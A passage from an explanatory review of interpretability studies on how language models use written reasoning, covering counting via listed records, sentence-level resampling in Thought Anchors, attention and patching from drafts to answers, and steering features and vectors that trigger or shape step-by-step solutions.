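Pretrained models seem to use a similar routine when they count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered records of cities and their scores through long essays and asked models to count the records. They compared twelve models or pairs of models with and without written reasoning. When models answered immediately, their median accuracy in texts of 1,000 tokens was 100 per cent with three records, 30 per cent with ten and zero with twenty. Over texts of up to 20,000 tokens, written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

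When Qwen3-8B answered immediately, some of its heads spread their attention over all the records at once. When it reasoned in writing, it listed the records in turn, and certain heads attended mainly to the one it was about to list. Shan and colleagues removed the 128 of the model's 1,152 heads that they had selected for this behaviour. This raised the rate of failures to list the next record by 60 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 10. It also made every final count wrong, compared with 37 per cent for the random heads.

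That test covered only ten lists, but a larger one on a related task gave a similar result. The researchers asked Qwen for a record by its place in the text, such as the seventh, and removed the heads most active in this task. As it worked through the records, Qwen named the next one correctly 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.1 per cent when random heads were removed instead. These figures measure accuracy on single lookups, not final answers. They fit the results of masking retrieval heads in Mistral 7B, but they don't show that the same heads keep count.

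To find out where the final count comes from, Shan and colleagues let the model finish its list, then set some activations to zero just before it gave the total. Qwen still got 97 per cent of the counts right, the same as before, when they erased the records in the original text, but only 1 per cent when they erased the written list. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B got 70 per cent right without the original records, also unchanged, and 15 per cent without the list. The contrast is large enough to conclude that both models take the total from what they have written, even though erasing a whole list is a drastic change.

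Shan and colleagues also argue that the models keep an internal counter, even when the list has no numbers. They copied the activations for, say, the sixth item in a list over those for the fifth. In 24 of 30 such trials, Qwen continued with the seventh record and left out the sixth. This never happened when they copied the fifth item's own activations back in. The experiment shows that the model uses these activations to select the next record. But the sixth item's activations also encode which city it names, so the model could look for the record that follows that city without keeping count. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they transferred information about the item's position and its city together.

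### Which sentences change the answer?

The solution to a hard maths problem can take many courses, unlike a list of records, which follows a fixed routine. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sentences that determine which course a solution takes. They used a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger reasoning model R1, meaning that it was trained on R1's written solutions. They chose ten problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

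To measure how much each sentence of the reasoning affected the final answer, researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the answers from the two sets, leaving out continuations from the first set that began with a sentence of similar meaning. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation.

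A solution still needs its calculations, and when the researchers instead forced the model to answer straight after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a plan often makes the calculations that follow it almost inevitable. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumed that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Once the model had chosen this approach, it was bound to multiply 5 by 4, so a sentence that makes it check the approach matters more than the multiplication.

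Bogdan and colleagues also found heads that focus sharply on a few earlier sentences, and called them receiver heads. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences, at 0.22 on average. Receiver heads were also not very unusual in the sentences they attended to. The attention patterns of the 16 strongest correlated at 0.60 with each other, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. The resampling results are therefore much better evidence about which sentences matter, although they apply to problems the model could easily have answered correctly or incorrectly, and on an easy problem probably no single sentence would change the answer.

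### From the reasoning to the answer

Reasoning models usually write a long draft and then a separate, tidier answer, so they could in principle ignore the draft. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three smaller distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They suppressed the draft by inserting a first-person statement that the thinking was finished. On MATH-500, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher with the draft than without it. This difference probably understates the value of written reasoning, because the models were still prompted to reason step by step and could do so in the answer.

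As the model wrote its answer, some heads in the middle layers attended to its draft in order, starting at the beginning and often continuing as far as a word such as "wait" that introduces a check or a second attempt. Few of these heads were among the strongest retrieval or induction heads, so they may do more than copy individual words. But the pattern would be much the same if the model were only summarising its draft.

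Patching provides causal evidence that models use their drafts at least some of the time. In a controlled setting, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the activations of important words in the draft could change the final answer. The information appeared to reach the answer through the middle layers. But models can also rely on things they haven't written, so a draft may not describe everything that influenced the answer.

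In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tried to locate the attention heads that carry reasoning to the answer. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 32 simple word problems. The model first solved each problem in writing, and the researchers saved every head's output at every word of the solution. They then had the model answer the same problem immediately and inserted the saved outputs at the point after "The answer is".

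Inserting the output of one head at a time had very little effect on the model's predictions. When the researchers inserted the outputs of the most effective heads together, the predictions moved clearly towards those the model makes after written reasoning. These outputs could have contained the finished answer, so as a control the researchers inserted outputs from the solution to a different problem, which could not supply the right numbers. The predictions still moved in the same direction, though less far, and random activations had no such effect. Part of what the heads carry therefore seems to be general, but it could be as simple as information about the format of the answer.

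Dura and colleagues also removed the selected heads while the model reasoned in writing:

| Heads removed | Correct answers with written reasoning |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6% |
| Selected with activations from written solutions | 0% |
| Selected with random activations | 12.5% |
| Chosen at random | 37.5% |

The third row weakens the comparison with randomly chosen heads. Heads that the researchers selected by their response to meaningless input were almost as important, and the difference between 0 and 12.5 per cent is only four problems. The selection method may mainly find heads that are easy to disrupt. The heads in the second row also mattered for bare sums such as 14 + 312, where removing them cut accuracy from 34.4 to 9.4 per cent. Dura and colleagues therefore describe them as supporting reasoning among other things, which seems right.

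### What makes a model start reasoning in writing?

People usually get a model to reason in writing by asking it to. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, got a model to do this by changing its activations at a single token. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break each activation down into a few features. They gave a model 1,000 GSM8K questions twice, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning. They then selected the features that differed most between the two prompts at the first generated token and tested which improved the answers when strengthened.

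In the main experiment, the researchers strengthened the chosen feature only at the first generated token, while still prompting the model to give just the answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on new GSM8K questions and the average number of tokens it wrote.

| Model | Answer only | Answer only, with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5% (17 tokens) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
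| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |

The feature also improved most models' answers to logic puzzles, but it did not reliably help with GPQA's science questions, where step-by-step prompts did not help either.

He and colleagues interpret the feature as a trigger for a latent reasoning mechanism. But the steered models wrote far more tokens than the unsteered ones, which suggests that the feature may simply make them begin a worked solution, after which each written step leads to the next. This would also explain why changing one token is enough, and why the feature is normally active at the start of a solution and then fades.

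The feature responds to more than the style of a worked solution. When the researchers asked for a restatement of the problem with words such as "First" and "Next" but no calculations, the feature was even less active than when they asked for the answer alone. When they suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B throughout its step-by-step solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 per cent, although the solutions stayed about as long. The features evidently affect more than length, but many kinds of damage could produce long, wrong solutions, and the main results include no comparison with suppressing 25 unrelated features.

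These results make it more plausible that pushing a model along the reasoning direction works by making it write out a calculation it would otherwise have skipped. He and colleagues tested a similar direction, the average difference between activations under the two prompts. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K to 68.4 per cent, nearly as much as the single feature did, but hardly helped Qwen3-4B.

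Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They left all of a model's weights as they were and used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train only a steering vector. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added after the last layer closed more than half of the performance gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained. Because no layer comes after this vector, it can only make some tokens more likely and can't change how the model works out a problem within a pass.

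The vector favoured the token "To" most, mainly as the first word of the solution. When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt, the original model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the favoured word was "Step", with a smaller effect. Solutions that start with "To" presumably tend to go on to state the goal and a method. A large part of the apparent gain from training can therefore come from a better opening rather than a new ability to reason.

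A vector one layer earlier did even better. In Qwen, it worked mostly through the last MLP and directly on the output, and it changed the attention patterns little. Besides "To", it made words that continue the work more likely, such as "calculations" where the model would otherwise have written "solution". The vector may keep the model from finishing too early.

### What does training for reasoning add?

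Even after a good opening, a model still has to check results and abandon approaches at the right times. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) propose that base models can already take steps like these and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to do so. To test this, they tried to reproduce a trained model's performance by steering its base model.

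The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to sort the trained model's sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector for the base model. The base model then solved new problems while the trained model predicted each next token alongside it. If both predicted the same token, the base model wrote it without help. If their predictions differed, the researchers used the trained model's activation to identify which kind of reasoning should come next and added the corresponding vector to the base model.

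They measured success as the share of the gap between the two models that steering closed. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, solved 69.5 per cent of GSM8K problems on its own and 95.5 per cent with steering, while the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 97.2 per cent:

(95.5 − 69.5) / (97.2 − 69.5) = 0.94

| Trained version of Qwen2.5-32B | Training | Gap closed on GSM8K | Gap closed on MATH-500 |
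|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of R1's solutions | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

Across three sets of maths problems, steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but an average of only about 11 per cent for the five whose training included imitation.

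In the reinforcement-learning models, the researchers steered only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens, but the results depended heavily on when they steered and which vector they used. In two of these models, steering closed about 77 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. When the researchers picked the kind of reasoning at random at each disagreement, steering closed only 20 to 28 per cent. When they used the right kinds of reasoning at random moments, it closed 28 per cent in the larger model and made the smaller one perform worse than it did without steering. Random vectors of the same length made both models worse.

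The result therefore depends heavily on the trained model, which compares its own prediction with the base model's at every token. The researchers had also trained the vectors to make the base model write what the trained model would have written. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most of the steps if another model chooses when to take them, but not that this choice is easy. If plans and changes of course decide how a solution ends, as *Thought Anchors* suggests, knowing when to make them is a large part of solving the problem.

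The contrast between the two kinds of training is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that a model learning to imitate R1 must learn ways of reasoning that its base model lacks, whereas reinforcement learning builds on what the model already does. Steering closed more of the gap in larger distilled models, which fits this explanation if larger base models already have more of R1's methods. But the researchers acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what imitation teaches. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering closed almost none of the gap to the distilled version, yet earlier research had found a direction in that base model that causes the distilled version to backtrack. This suggests the base model already had some of what it needed to reason like the distilled version, even though steering with these vectors did not make use of it.
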